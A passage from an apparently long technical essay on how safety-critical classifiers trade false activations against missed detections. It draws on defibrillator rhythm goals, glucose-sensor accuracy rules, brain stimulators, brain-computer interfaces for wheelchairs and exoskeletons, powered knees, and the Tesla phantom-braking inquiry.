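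Doctors accepted frequent false shocks in the early 2000s because the benefit was large. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* (Leong, Arnold and Whinnett, 2024) reports that ICDs reduced deaths over five years by 23% in SCD-HeFT, a trial from that period. That reduction is net of any deaths that false shocks caused.

### Goals for external defibrillators

An automated external defibrillator (AED) is a portable defibrillator found in places such as stations and offices. A rescuer attaches pads to a person who has collapsed, and the device analyses the heart rhythm and advises whether to shock. In 1997, the American Heart Association published separate accuracy goals for each type of rhythm, which apply to signals free of interference.

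| Rhythm | Goal | Lower confidence limit |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation | sensitivity above 90% | 87% |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | sensitivity above 75% | 67% |
| Normal rhythm | specificity above 99% | 97% |
| Asystole (no electrical activity) | specificity above 95% | 92% |
| Other rhythms that need no shock | specificity above 95% | 88% |

Krauthamer, Gomatam and Tovar, three scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explain in *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs* (2010) that the goals differ between heart rhythms because the risks and benefits of a shock differ. Shocking a normal heartbeat can disrupt it, so this error has the strictest limit. In asystole there is no heartbeat to disrupt, and the main harm from a false shock is that it interrupts chest compressions. The goal for tachycardia is looser than the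 goal for fibrillation because some patients with tachycardia still have a pulse. *A review of progress and an advanced method for shock advice algorithms* likewise ranks specificity above sensitivity, because a mistaken shock could cause a cardiac arrest.

The right-hand column gives a one-sided 90% confidence limit to allow for small test sets. The minimum test set has 250 recordings that need a shock and 300 that don't. If 50 of the recordings are rapid tachycardias and the device scores exactly 75% on them, the lower limit is about 67%, the figure in the table. A device can therefore meet the goals even if the test doesn't show that its true accuracy exceeds them. Showing with 90% confidence that specificity on normal rhythm is above 99% takes about 230 normal recordings without an error.

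Manufacturers often test far more recordings than the minimum. ZOLL's *Ecg analysis algorithm accuracy*, a page from one AED's manual, reports 2,205 recordings of normal rhythm and 535 of coarse fibrillation. The device's sensitivity for fibrillation was 97.4%, with a lower limit of 95.7%, well above the goal.

The goals have also passed into national and international standards. IEC (2018) published an edition of the defibrillator standard IEC 60601-2-4 with a clause on rhythm detectors, and IEC now also offers a version with a second amendment, dated 2026. SIST (2025), Slovenia's standards institute, circulated a draft of this amendment. Its stated aim was to align the standard with newer general standards for medical equipment, which gives no reason to expect new accuracy limits. The draft does revise how quickly an AED must be ready. It allows frequently used models 30 seconds from the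 start of rhythm analysis until they can give a shock at full energy.

### Precision when a rescuer arms the device

An AED can work well with a specificity that would be far too low for an implant, because people attach it only to someone who appears to be in cardiac arrest. Krauthamer and colleagues calculate its precision from a hospital study in which 23% of adults and 14% of children with an apparent cardiac arrest had a shockable rhythm. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, advice to shock would be right 96.4% of the time for adults and 93.6% for children. At a specificity of 95%, the lowest the goals allow for most rhythms, the figure for children would drop to about 75%.

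An ICD monitors a heart that beats normally nearly all the time, so with a specificity of 99% per decision it would give false shocks very often.

Rescuers also make mistakes. AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals* summarises three years of AED use by emergency crews in Boston. The devices had a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 99.9%, and the reviewers found 132 errors in 3,448 uses. Slightly more than half of these errors depended on the operator. Common causes included patient movement during analysis, which a test on clean recordings would not reveal.

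### Field results

Chest compressions keep some blood flowing but distort the heart signal, so rescuers usually stop every two minutes to let the AED analyse the rhythm. Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*, evaluated a device that starts its analysis during compressions. After at least a minute of compressions, it can act on a 16-second analysis of the distorted signal. If this suggests a shockable rhythm, the rescuers stop and the device analyses five seconds of clean signal. It advises a shock only if the second analysis also finds a shockable rhythm.

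The Paris Fire Brigade used the device on 285 patients. Across all analyses, it advised a shock for 657 of 692 shockable rhythms (94.9%) and correctly withheld one in 617 of 619 cases of asystole (99.7%). It also correctly withheld a shock in 1,077 of 1,085 cases of other non-shockable rhythms, excluding normal rhythm (99.3%). All three results meet the association's goals.

These totals combine two procedures with very different error rates. When the device ran a single analysis without compressions, it wrongly advised a shock in 7 of 255 non-shockable cases, or 2.7%. With the two-step procedure, it did so in 3 of 1,465, or 0.2%. The second step therefore removed nearly all the false advice but also caused some missed rhythms, so the two steps together found 91.4% of fibrillations. A miss usually only delayed the shock, because the device analysed the rhythm again within a minute or so.

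The study recorded only 16 analyses of normal rhythm, too few to show how well the device handles a normal heartbeat. All 16 were correct. Didon and colleagues report a lower confidence limit of 100% for this result, but an exact calculation gives 87%. They included only patients for whom the AED had advised a shock at the first analysis. This excluded anyone whose fibrillation the AED missed at that point, which partly explains why the single analysis found all 283 fibrillations. The authors included staff of Schiller, the device's manufacturer.

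The first step also caused milder false activations. In 76 of 271 patients (28%), it stopped compressions at least once for a rhythm that needed no shock. The median pause was ten seconds. The device uses a graded response, interrupting compressions on weak evidence and advising a shock only on strong evidence.

Children's heart rhythms are harder for some detectors to classify, because a child's heart normally beats faster than an adult's. Menant, Lavignasse and colleagues (2025), in *Automated external defibrillator*, analysed 1,600 recordings from cardiac arrests in children in and around Paris. The defibrillators missed 9 of 85 shockable rhythms and wrongly classified 3 of the 1,515 other rhythms as shockable.

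| Shockable rhythm | Recordings | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | 73 | 2 |
| Fine ventricular fibrillation | 6 | 3 |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | 6 | 4 |

The overall sensitivity of 89.4% mostly reflects the device's performance on the common rhythm. For rapid tachycardia, sensitivity was 33% (two of six recordings), far below the goal of 75%. This could be chance, but if the recordings were independent, a device with a true sensitivity of 75% would detect two or fewer of the six less than 4% of the time. Some of the missed rhythms were just under the device's limit of 150 beats a minute. Another was so fast that it resembled electrical noise from muscles. In all three false positives, the device counted beats twice because of a large wave after each heartbeat.

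The misses occurred in seven children. Five regained a pulse before reaching hospital, and two are known to have survived to discharge. It isn't possible to tell from these outcomes what difference an earlier shock would have made. No separate accuracy goals exist for children, so Menant and colleagues used those for adults.

### A neural network that falls short on normal rhythm

Lim and colleagues trained a neural network to remove the distortion from chest compressions, so that an existing, FDA-approved algorithm could classify the cleaned signal. They combined 464 clean heart recordings with 40 recordings of real compressions. The network raised the share of fibrillations that the algorithm detected in the distorted signals from 72% to 94.1%, but specificity for normal rhythm was 98.82%, just below the required 99%.

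The researchers then added a second stage that cleans the signal again, using a network trained mostly on shockable rhythms if the first result is "shock" and one trained mostly on the other rhythms if it is "no shock". When the two results disagree, the system withholds a decision. This raised specificity for normal rhythm to 99.30% and sensitivity for fibrillation to 97.5%, and left 3.63% of all recordings undecided.

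Those percentages leave out the undecided cases, which include 6.7% of fibrillations. If they are counted, the system immediately recognised about 91% of fibrillations, fewer than the single network did, but it cut false advice on normal rhythm by about two fifths. Letting the second network overrule the first hardly improved the results, so the second network was useful for identifying doubtful cases.

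The difference between 98.82% and 99% is also smaller than the uncertainty in the test. The normal recordings came from 169 people, and pairing each recording with 40 recordings of compressions doesn't increase that number. If the errors depended mainly on the person, 1.18% would correspond to two people. A larger sample could put either version of the system on either side of the goal. The test also mixed in the compressions at one fixed strength, whereas real ones vary.

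A short pause in compressions may avoid much of the problem. In *Deep Learning Strategy for Sliding ECG Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a network that analysed five seconds of signal missed two of the association's goals during compressions, but met all four tested once compressions had stopped for between one and two seconds.

### Insulin pumps

An automated insulin pump receives a glucose reading from a sensor under the skin, typically every five minutes, and adjusts the dose. If the reading is falsely high, the pump gives too much insulin, and blood sugar can fall far enough to cause confusion, seizures or death. If the reading is falsely low, the pump reduces or stops the insulin. Stopping insulin is safe only for a limited time, because after several hours without enough of it, acids can build up in the blood, a condition called ketoacidosis that can also be fatal.

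A simplified dose calculation shows how much a single reading can matter:

correction dose = (reading − target) / fall in glucose per unit of insulin

Suppose a person's glucose is 100 mg/dL, which is normal, but the sensor reads 250. If the pump's target is 110 and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the pump would give 2.8 units, enough to lower glucose by 140 mg/dL, which is more than the person has. Real pumps cap their doses, spread them out, and allow for insulin that is still working, so a brief error does much less harm than this. Long errors matter more than brief ones.

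The control loop doesn't correct a constant sensor error. If a sensor reads 50% too high, a pump that aims for 110 mg/dL will bring the reading to 110 and the true level to 73, close to the usual limit of 70 for low blood sugar. If the sensor reads 40% too low, the same pump will hold the true level at 183. In both cases the pump will record blood sugar as on target.

An FDA regulation, 21 CFR 862.1355, sets numerical accuracy limits for glucose sensors that can drive insulin pumps. A manufacturer compares sensor readings with blood measurements and calculates the share of readings that fall within each of two margins. The lower one-sided 95% confidence limit for each share must exceed the figure in the table. The margins are 15% and 40% of the blood measurement, except for readings below 70 mg/dL, where they are 15 and 40 mg/dL.

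| Sensor reading | Share within 15% of blood value | Share within 40% of blood value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 85% | 98% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 70% | 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 80% | 99% |

Over the whole range, more than 87% of readings must be within 20% of the blood value. The test data must also contain none of the most dangerous errors, which are readings below 70 when the blood value is above 180 and readings above 180 when it is below 70. The regulation also limits readings that rise quickly while the true level is falling quickly, and the reverse.

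These limits group the results by the sensor's reading, which is what the pump acts on. They therefore resemble precision more than recall, and they depend on how much time participants spent at each glucose level. Using the confidence limit makes them stricter than the AED goals, because a small study needs a better result to pass.

But limits on the share of readings that can be wrong don't restrict how long an error lasts. At 288 readings a day, a 1% error rate allows about three wrong readings a day, which would have little effect on the dose if they were isolated. A sensor that was wrong for one whole day in every hundred would have the same error rate and could do serious harm.

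In November 2025, Abbott announced a correction for some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors, which could give falsely low readings over long periods. The company traced the problem to one production line and estimated that three million affected sensors had gone to the United States. It had received 736 reports worldwide of severe events that might be linked to the problem, and reports of seven deaths, all outside the United States. Users who trust a falsely low reading may eat sugar they don't need or skip insulin they do need, and a pump that receives such readings may withhold insulin automatically.

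Abbott's figures don't give a rate of harm, because the reports are worldwide while the three million sensors are only those in one country, and the link to harm is possible rather than confirmed. The figures do show why designers can't assume that falsely low readings are harmless. Approval tests on a sample of sensors also offer little protection against a manufacturing fault that later appears on one production line.

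### Brain stimulators

Far more false activations are acceptable in responsive brain stimulators than in defibrillators. The best known, NeuroPace's RNS System, has been available in the United States since 2013 for adults whose epilepsy resists drugs. Electrodes in or on the brain record its activity, and when the device detects a pattern that a doctor has selected, it delivers brief electrical pulses. It commonly stimulates the brain hundreds of times a day or more, although most patients have far fewer seizures.

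Suppose a patient has one seizure every three days and the device stimulates 1,000 times a day. At most one stimulation in 3,000 can come at the start of a seizure, a precision of about 0.03%. Under the expected-cost rule, this is worthwhile if the stimulation works and failing to respond to a seizure is at least 3,000 times as bad as one unneeded stimulation. That ratio is easy to believe because the patient normally can't feel the stimulation, whereas 1,000 defibrillator shocks a day would be unbearable. If each stimulation lasts 0.2 seconds, all 1,000 take little more than three minutes a day.

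The device's main trial provides some evidence that the unneeded pulses do little harm. All 191 patients had the implant, but for three months it stimulated only half of them. Seizures fell by 38% in the stimulated group and by 17% in the other, and the two groups had similar rates of adverse events. The comparison measures the combined effect of all the pulses, whether or not a seizure was about to start, which is what matters to the patient. Three months is too short to rule out slow or rare harm.

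False activations are also hard to define for brain stimulators that treat epilepsy, because doctors often set the detector to respond to short bursts of abnormal activity that may never become seizures. Patients in long-term studies improved gradually over several years, which suggests that repeated stimulation may change the brain's activity as well as interrupt individual seizures. If so, some pulses that seem unnecessary contribute to the treatment, and a more precise detector might make it less effective.

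False detections are tolerable only if the pulse stays mild. A stronger current, or an electrode near an area that controls movement or speech, could make each unneeded pulse noticeable or disruptive. Doctors would then have to raise the detection threshold or reduce the current. Unneeded pulses also drain the battery, and replacing it requires another operation.

### ISO 14971 and FDA guidance on AI

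Manufacturers of all these devices use ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Its 2019 edition requires them to identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of harm, reduce the risks and evaluate the remaining risk. It splits the probability of harm into the chance that a hazardous situation arises and the chance that this situation leads to harm, much like the factors in the harm formula. For a classifier, this analysis should cover both false activations and missed detections. ISO 14971 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so each manufacturer has to define and justify its own criteria.

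The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices takes a similar approach. It recommends that manufacturers report suitable performance measures with confidence intervals, test on data that represent the intended patients, report results separately for relevant patient groups, and plan how to detect a decline in performance after release. It sets no general minimum for sensitivity or specificity. A single minimum would make little sense, because a false-positive rate that is tolerable in a brain stimulator could be lethal in a defibrillator.

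The FDA has separate guidance on retraining, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. A manufacturer can submit a plan that lists the changes it intends to make to a model, the tests for each new version and the results required to pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The manufacturer proposes the pass marks, and the FDA reviews them. For an AED, the plan could require every new version to meet the heart association's goals.

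## Assistive devices driven by the user's signals

A powered hand, wheelchair or robot arm that takes commands from its user's brain, muscles or eyes has to infer what the user wants from signals that never stop. People tense their shoulders when they laugh, blink many times a minute and think about moving without meaning to move. The device also has no record of what the user wanted, whereas a doctor can usually tell from the heartbeat recorded by a defibrillator whether the patient needed a shock.

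### Recognising rest

Suppose a wheelchair user gives ten commands an hour and each takes two seconds. The chair has to respond to the user's signals for 20 seconds and ignore them for the other 59 minutes and 40 seconds. Engineers call this the idle problem. A classifier with only the classes "left" and "right" will always output one of them, so it needs a third class, "rest", or a separate switch that the user operates to activate the device. Rest is hard to train for because it includes eating, arguing and watching television, and developers usually record only a few minutes of someone sitting still.

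*Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* (Luo, Angrick and colleagues, 2023) reports false detections in two kinds of use. The participant had ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. A decoder recognised six spoken commands, such as "up" and "enter", using signals from a grid of electrodes on the surface of his brain. While he moved around a board of symbols, it detected speech that hadn't happened 0.19 times a minute, or about 11 times an hour. When he used the same decoder to operate a lamp, a radio and a television, the rate rose to 0.71 a minute, or about 43 an hour.

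He also gave fewer commands to the real devices because he had to look through the options and wait for each device to respond. The extra idle time may explain part of the increase, but he used the devices in only nine sessions. The sessions with the board lasted just under five minutes on average, so they don't show what would happen over an afternoon.

To switch the system on, he had to say "enter" three times in a row. If each false detection is equally likely to be any of the six commands, three in a row will all be "enter" one time in 216. At 43 false detections an hour, the system would switch itself on about once every five hours, and more often if "enter" made up more than a sixth of the false detections.

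### A brain-controlled click

*A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface* (Candrea, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler device from the same clinical trial. A man with ALS attempted a brief grasp whenever he wanted to click. Ten times a second, a neural network classified his brain signals as "rest" or "grasp", and the system produced a click when enough of the last seven outputs were "grasp". It then blocked further clicks for one second. He spelled sentences by clicking when a moving highlight reached the row or column he wanted.

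The network learned from 44 minutes of recordings and then ran for three months without retraining. The researchers first required all seven votes to be "grasp", and later only four of the seven. The table gives the medians over nine sessions with each setting.

| | Seven votes | Four votes |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts detected | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| False clicks an hour | 1.74 | 6.03 |
| Delay before the click appeared | 0.93 s | 0.68 s |
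| Correct characters a minute | 9.1 | 10.2 |

The differences in delay and spelling speed were statistically significant, but those in detection (P = 0.057) and false clicks (P = 0.20) were not. Nine sessions are too few to rule out a real difference in false clicks. All the seven-vote sessions came before the four-vote sessions, so practice may have contributed to the better results with four votes.

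False clicks were more frequent on average than the medians indicate. The researchers' 95% confidence intervals for the mean run from 2.4 to 14 false clicks an hour with seven votes and from 5 to 18 with four. A mean well above the median suggests that a few bad sessions produced many of the false clicks.

Stricter voting also helped far less than it would have against independent errors. If the network had wrongly and independently output "grasp" in 5% of idle decisions, then by the voting formula, requiring seven votes instead of four would have made false clicks over 100,000 times rarer. The median fell by a factor of only 3.5, as one would expect if most false clicks came from long runs of errors.

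The man attempted about 12 grasps a minute, and the researchers counted any click within 1.5 seconds of an attempt as correct. That left about 42 seconds a minute in which a click could count as false. He spent that time watching the screen and waiting for his next letter. The researchers identified his attempts by filming his hand, which was possible only because he could still move his fingers a little and wouldn't work with someone who was completely paralysed.

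Retraining can increase false activations even when it improves recall. In a simulation, Candrea and colleagues retrained the network on data from earlier spelling sessions. Recall rose from 97.3% to 99.1%, but false clicks rose from 9 to 38 an hour. After almost four months, the original detector's recall dropped sharply. The researchers found no fault in the equipment and no change in the man's health, and had to train a new detector.

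### The same error rates on a wheelchair

With four votes, the speller received nearly 700 correct clicks an hour, so six false ones left its precision at 99%. The user could correct each mistake in a few seconds. If somebody gave a wheelchair ten commands an hour, the same detector would have a precision of 62% with four votes and 85% with seven. Over a 16-hour day, it would start the chair by mistake 96 times with four votes and 28 times with seven. These figures optimistically assume that the error rates stay the same during idle time.

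The man preferred the four-vote setting, even though the researchers expected more false clicks. Going by the medians, it detected about 20 more of his clicks an hour and added about four false ones, so the change was worthwhile unless a false click bothered him about five times as much as a missed one. At ten commands an hour, the same change would detect only 0.3 more commands and still add four false activations, so it would make sense only if a miss were at least 15 times as bad as a false activation. The same person could reasonably choose four votes for a speller and seven for a wheelchair.

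Even seven votes would be far too few for a strong powered hand. The resulting rate of 1.74 false closures an hour is about 17,000 times the limit of 10⁻⁴ in the example in the section on targets. An arming step or a limit on force would have to provide most of the protection.

How far a wheelchair moves after a false activation depends on how the user stops it. In *Evaluation of Switch and Continuous Navigation Paradigms to Command a Brain-Controlled Wheelchair*, Fernández-Rodríguez, Velasco-Álvarez and colleagues (2018) compared two control methods. In continuous mode, the chair rolled for as long as the user imagined moving their right hand. In switch mode, imagining the movement once started the chair and imagining it again stopped it. Fifteen able-bodied people volunteered, but the researchers excluded five because the classifier misread their signals more than 30% of the time.

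The other ten drove along a straight path with two zones, and were supposed to keep the chair still for up to a minute in each. They stayed in a zone for an average of 42 seconds in continuous mode and 24 seconds in switch mode. These averages include about eight seconds of rolling, so the chair stood still for about 34 and 16 seconds. They stayed for the full minute in nine of 20 attempts in continuous mode and one of 20 in switch mode.

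A false activation in continuous mode usually moved the chair only a few centimetres before the signal dropped and the chair stopped. In switch mode, the chair kept rolling until the user's signal fell below the threshold and then stayed above it for about a second. The chair took five or six seconds to cover a metre, and a faster one would go further before the user could stop it.

Switch mode nevertheless had the higher accuracy, 72% against 59%. It was much better at keeping the chair moving, and users crossed each driving section in 15 seconds instead of 42. A single accuracy figure doesn't show that continuous mode would be safer for someone waiting at a kerb and switch mode for someone already crossing the road.

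### An eye-movement veto for a hand exoskeleton

A second signal can let the user cancel a movement that the first one started. Witkowski, Cortese and colleagues (2014), in *Enhancing brain-machine interface (BMI) control of a hand exoskeleton using electrooculography (EOG)*, tested this on a motorised frame that closes its wearer's fingers. Twelve healthy volunteers closed the hand by imagining a grasp, which scalp electrodes detected. Closing it fully took five seconds. In one condition, they could also reopen the hand by looking all the way to the left or right.

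When the volunteers were supposed to keep the hand open for five seconds, it closed by an average of 36% of its full range with brain signals alone and 12% with the eye veto. The veto hardly changed intended closing, which was 64% without it and 61% with it.

The researchers had set a safety limit of 25% for unwanted closing. They reasoned that most everyday objects are smaller than 75% of an open hand's span, so the wearer could stop the movement before the fingers pressed on anything. With brain signals alone, the hand exceeded the limit in 46% of the periods and closed by as much as 62%. With the veto, it exceeded the limit in 10% of the periods and never closed by more than 28%.

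This limit is based on the size of objects, not on a tolerable rate of injury, so it doesn't set how often the hand may exceed it. If idle time consisted of five-second periods like those in the test, the hand would exceed the limit about 70 times an hour at a 10% failure rate.

The veto worked because the volunteers were watching the hand and had instructions to keep it open. In the pauses between these periods, when they had no such instructions, false positives fell only from 29% of decisions to 23%. The volunteers used the eye signal in 61% of trials, and a wearer talking over dinner might be less attentive. A wearer who glances sideways while holding a cup may also trigger the veto by accident, making the hand open and drop the cup.

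### Blink switches and muscle stimulation

Eye signals are stronger than brain signals recorded from the scalp, so they make better switches. In *A Hybrid BCI Based on SSVEP and EOG for Robotic Arm Control* (2020), Zhu, Li and colleagues had users blink three times within 1.2 seconds to turn a control screen on or off. The screen showed 15 flickering buttons, and the system used brain signals to identify which one the user was looking at. The triple-blink switch averaged 0.01 false activations a minute, compared with 1.46 for an earlier switch they cite that was based on imagined movement.

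The reported average of 0.6 false activations an hour comes from two events, one each in two of the 11 people tested. If every test lasted about 15 minutes, as it did for those two people, the total testing time was under three hours. Two events in that time give an upper bound of about 2.3 an hour at 95% confidence.

The researchers counted false triple blinks only while the buttons were flickering, when a false activation would turn the screen off and leave the arm still. The dangerous error is a false activation that turns the screen on while the user is resting. The system would then choose a command every 5.5 seconds and carry it out unless the user winked to cancel it. It recognised 93.5% of winks, but a user who hadn't noticed the screen was on would have no reason to wink.

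False activations matter less when the action is mild. In *On the way home*, Zulauf-Czaja, Al-Taleb and colleagues (2021) tested a headset system that detects attempts to move the hand and then bends and straightens the wrist with electrical pulses to the muscles. The researchers intended it for home use but tested it in a hospital, with eight people who had recent spinal cord injuries. Between 4.6% and 10.4% of trials were false positives, depending on the person. In a session of 30 trials, that is one to three unneeded wrist movements, which do little harm during exercise. Users rated the system 4.4 out of 5 on average for being safe and secure.

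These percentages can't be converted into false activations per idle hour, because every trial included a cue to move. The researchers also ruled out missed detections by definition, since the device always responded to the signal as programmed. A user's failed attempt to start the pulses therefore didn't count as a miss.

### False activations at rest in a 2026 pilot

Some recent work directly measures the errors a classifier makes while the user is at rest. Majeed, Masood and Abdullah (2026), in *MoCap-Referenced Neck–Shoulder sEMG–IMU Decoding for Discrete Assistive Commands*, placed muscle and motion sensors on the necks and shoulders of six healthy young men. The men made seven movements, such as shrugging one shoulder or turning the head, that could serve as commands for people who can't use their hands. The classifier also had "rest" as an eighth category.

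When the researchers trained and tested a separate classifier for each man, the best ones averaged 96% accuracy. They then tested classifiers on a man whose data they had not used in training. The table shows the best classifier for each set of signals.

| Signals used | Accuracy | False activations at rest |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle signals, keeping only commands with detected motion | 63.8% | 24.6% |
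| Muscle and motion signals | 62.1% | 19.6% |
| Muscle signals alone | 60.5% | 25.6% |
| Motion signals alone | 33.9% | 14.2% |

The last column gives the share of decisions during rest that the classifier labelled as a command. A developer who chose by accuracy would pick the first row, which is 1.7 percentage points more accurate than the second but has a false activation rate five points higher. At eight decisions a second, that difference adds about 1,400 false activations per hour of rest. Neither version could safely control a wheelchair, since even the second would produce about 5,600 per hour of rest.

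With only six men, the order of the first two rows could be due to chance. The false-activation rate in the second row had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, which is possible only if the classifier misread more than 80% of one man's rest. For most of the others, it must have done much better than its average. New users would therefore need to calibrate such a device to their own signals, and the maker would need to check each person's false-activation rate at rest before letting the device move anything.

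Calibration in a laboratory may not be enough to prevent false activations. Majeed and colleagues took examples of rest from the quietest parts of recordings in which the men sat relaxed. They warn that a patient's rest may be less steady and look more like a command.

### Powered legs and the timing of an error

A powered knee adjusts its stiffness and push for level ground, slopes and stairs. In experimental legs, a classifier predicts which mode the wearer needs next. A powered leg has no simple safe state, because the wearer can't safely freeze halfway through a step. Depending on when it happens, the same error can go unnoticed or make the wearer stumble.

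While the artificial foot is on the ground, the knee carries the wearer's weight, so a sudden change in its stiffness or power can push the whole body off balance. The same change moves only the lower leg while the foot is in the air. *Adaptive estimation of continuous gait phase based on capacitive sensors* therefore argues that errors may matter little during the swing and a great deal while the foot is down. But the knee has to bend early in the swing so that the toes clear the ground, and an error then can cause a trip.

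Zhang, Liu and Huang (2015), in *Investigation of Timing to Switch Control Mode in Powered Knee Prostheses*, tested the effect of when a powered knee switches mode. Two people with above-knee amputations and five able-bodied people using a bent-knee adaptor walked on and off a ramp in a safety harness. An operator's program switched the knee to the correct mode at one of ten moments spread over two strides. Each person walked 120 trials, three for each combination of moment and type of transition.

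For every transition, the researchers found a window of three or four phases of the step in which switching made nobody unstable. In the able-bodied group, this window ran from shortly before the artificial foot left the ground until it landed again. Switching earlier or later made some people unstable, although nobody had to stop walking. For a transition onto the ramp, each badly timed switch coincided with an unusually large change in the mechanical work done by the knee. *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics* (*Control strategies*) reports a similar result from an experiment in which researchers deliberately put a powered leg in the wrong mode. The effect on balance depended on the phase of the step and on the change in mechanical work.

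Wearers reported instability for every switch that pushed their body's rotation outside its normal range, and for some switches that the researchers' measurements did not detect. A developer who relied on motion sensors alone would therefore miss some of the disturbances.

An actual trip is much more dangerous. In *Factors leading to falls in transfemoral prosthesis users*, researchers tripped six people with above-knee prostheses a total of 24 times, always on the side with the prosthesis. A harness caught them, and the researchers counted a trip as a fall when the harness took more than half of the person's weight.

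| When the trip happened | Trips | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the swing | 11 | 7 |
| Middle of the swing | 7 | 4 |
| Late in the swing | 6 | 2 |

Seven people without amputations had no falls in 190 trips, although they walked faster. The numbers for each phase are too small to establish that early trips are the worst, especially since two of the six prosthesis users fell every time. Physical obstructions caused the trips, not classifier errors, but the results suggest what could happen if an error left the knee too straight and the toe caught the ground.

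King, Eveld and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The prospective efficacy of stumble recovery responses in a powered knee prosthesis* that ordinary prostheses contribute to these falls partly because they can't supply the knee power that some stumble recovery responses require. They used a powered knee to study such responses. A knee that triggered these responses automatically could also activate falsely, and an unneeded recovery movement could disturb a normal step.

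Designers can let the classifier collect evidence throughout the step but allow the mode to change only during the safe window. This delays some changes by part of a stride. Even that delay could be dangerous if the ground changes abruptly, as at the top of a staircase, so the classifier has to recognise stairs before the wearer reaches them. According to *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics*, many commercial legs avoid the problem by having the wearer change modes manually. Zhang and colleagues describe manual methods, such as a remote control or a special body movement, as cumbersome and sometimes unreliable.

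### What standards and regulators require

In May 2021, the FDA issued guidance on implanted brain-computer interfaces that let people with paralysis or amputation control prosthetic limbs, wheelchairs, exoskeletons or computers. The agency recommends that manufacturers describe every part of the system, including its algorithms, and the guidance has sections on risk management, software and clinical testing. The agency calls these recommendations its initial thinking, and manufacturers may take another approach if it satisfies the law, so the guidance can't impose a binding limit on false activations. The guidance doesn't cover devices that aren't implanted, such as scalp electrodes, muscle sensors and blink switches.

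ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots, covers machines that carry people or assist their movements but excludes medical devices. It requires makers to control the risk from a robot's wrong decisions, which they can do by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting their effects. For safety functions such as an emergency stop, it relies on the performance levels of ISO 13849, a general standard for machine controls. These levels set hourly failure rates for the control system but don't limit how often a classifier mistakes rest for a command.

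The ISO 7176 series for wheelchairs includes tests of stability, brakes and the power and control system. These tests cover how a chair behaves after it receives a command, so a chair could pass them even if its brain-signal detector started it by mistake six times an hour.

Makers therefore have to set and justify their own limits on false activations, as is already expected of medical device makers under ISO 14971. Witkowski and colleagues gave a reason for their 25% limit that others can check, but a maker would also need to say how often the hand may exceed that limit and what injuries would result.

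### What users accept

Surveys give makers little help in setting a target for false activations per hour, because the preferences they report don't translate into a rate. According to *A Characterization of Brain-Computer Interface Performance Trade-Offs*, the features potential users most want include high accuracy, fast responses and a wide range of functions. Accuracy and speed conflict whenever a device waits for more evidence before it acts. *Defining Surgical Terminology and Risk for Brain Computer Interface Technologies* cites a large survey in which people with spinal cord injuries preferred an unobtrusive system that worked without help, even if it needed riskier surgery, to one that was unreliable or embarrassing to use.

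*Using brain-computer interfaces*, a review of social research, found that studies of potential users mostly examine usability and the users' expectations. For example, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Communication*, Branco, Pels and colleagues (2021) asked 28 Dutch people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed, which applications they wanted to control, which mental strategies they preferred and when they would like to hear about the technology.

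People who have used a device can give more specific answers. Four of Witkowski and colleagues' 12 volunteers said that the exoskeleton's unintended movements had frustrated them over time, though the session lasted only an hour. Fernández-Rodríguez and colleagues asked seven people who had used their wheelchair which control mode they preferred. Four chose continuous mode, which was better at keeping the chair still, and three of those four said that switch mode required them to change mental tasks quickly and pay closer attention. All these people were able-bodied and didn't depend on the devices, so they may have been more patient with errors than somebody who does, or less patient because they had less to gain.

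Candrea and colleagues recommend letting users adjust settings such as the number of votes. That works well for a speller, where a false click affects only the user. A wheelchair can also hit somebody else, so its maker should let the user choose only among settings that keep the risk to bystanders below a fixed limit.

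## Emergency braking and industrial robots

When a robot arm bolted to a factory floor makes an unneeded protective stop, the only harm is usually lost time. When a car brakes unnecessarily on a motorway, the car behind can hit it. Both systems work by reducing speed, and engineers tend to treat an unneeded stop by either one as a loss of time.

Suppose a car travelling at speed v suddenly loses Δv, and the driver behind brakes just as hard after a reaction time τ. The gap between them shrinks by Δv × τ, so the driver behind avoids a crash by following at a time gap of at least

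smallest safe gap = τ × Δv / v

If two cars are travelling at 70 mph and the one in front brakes, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs to be at least 0.43 seconds behind to avoid a collision when the front car slows by 20 mph, and at least 1.5 seconds behind when it stops. A driver following at one second would avoid the car in the first case but hit it in the second. A loaded lorry needs a longer gap in both cases because it can't brake as hard as a car.

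### The Tesla inquiry

In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into "phantom braking" in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026. According to NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in their lane. Many complaints mentioned sunny weather and shadows on the road.

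The inquiry covered adaptive cruise control and Tesla's driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. It did not cover automatic emergency braking, a separate function that runs whether or not those systems are on and sounds a warning when it brakes. The reported braking happened only with the assistance on, and drivers typically cancelled it by pressing the accelerator.

The agency had 1,182 complaints and Tesla had 25,731 reports, about 22 times as many. Without duplicates, the total was 25,900. The document also gives a count of 3,547 unique vehicles. If that count covers all the reports, about one car in 200 had at least one report, and those cars averaged seven each.

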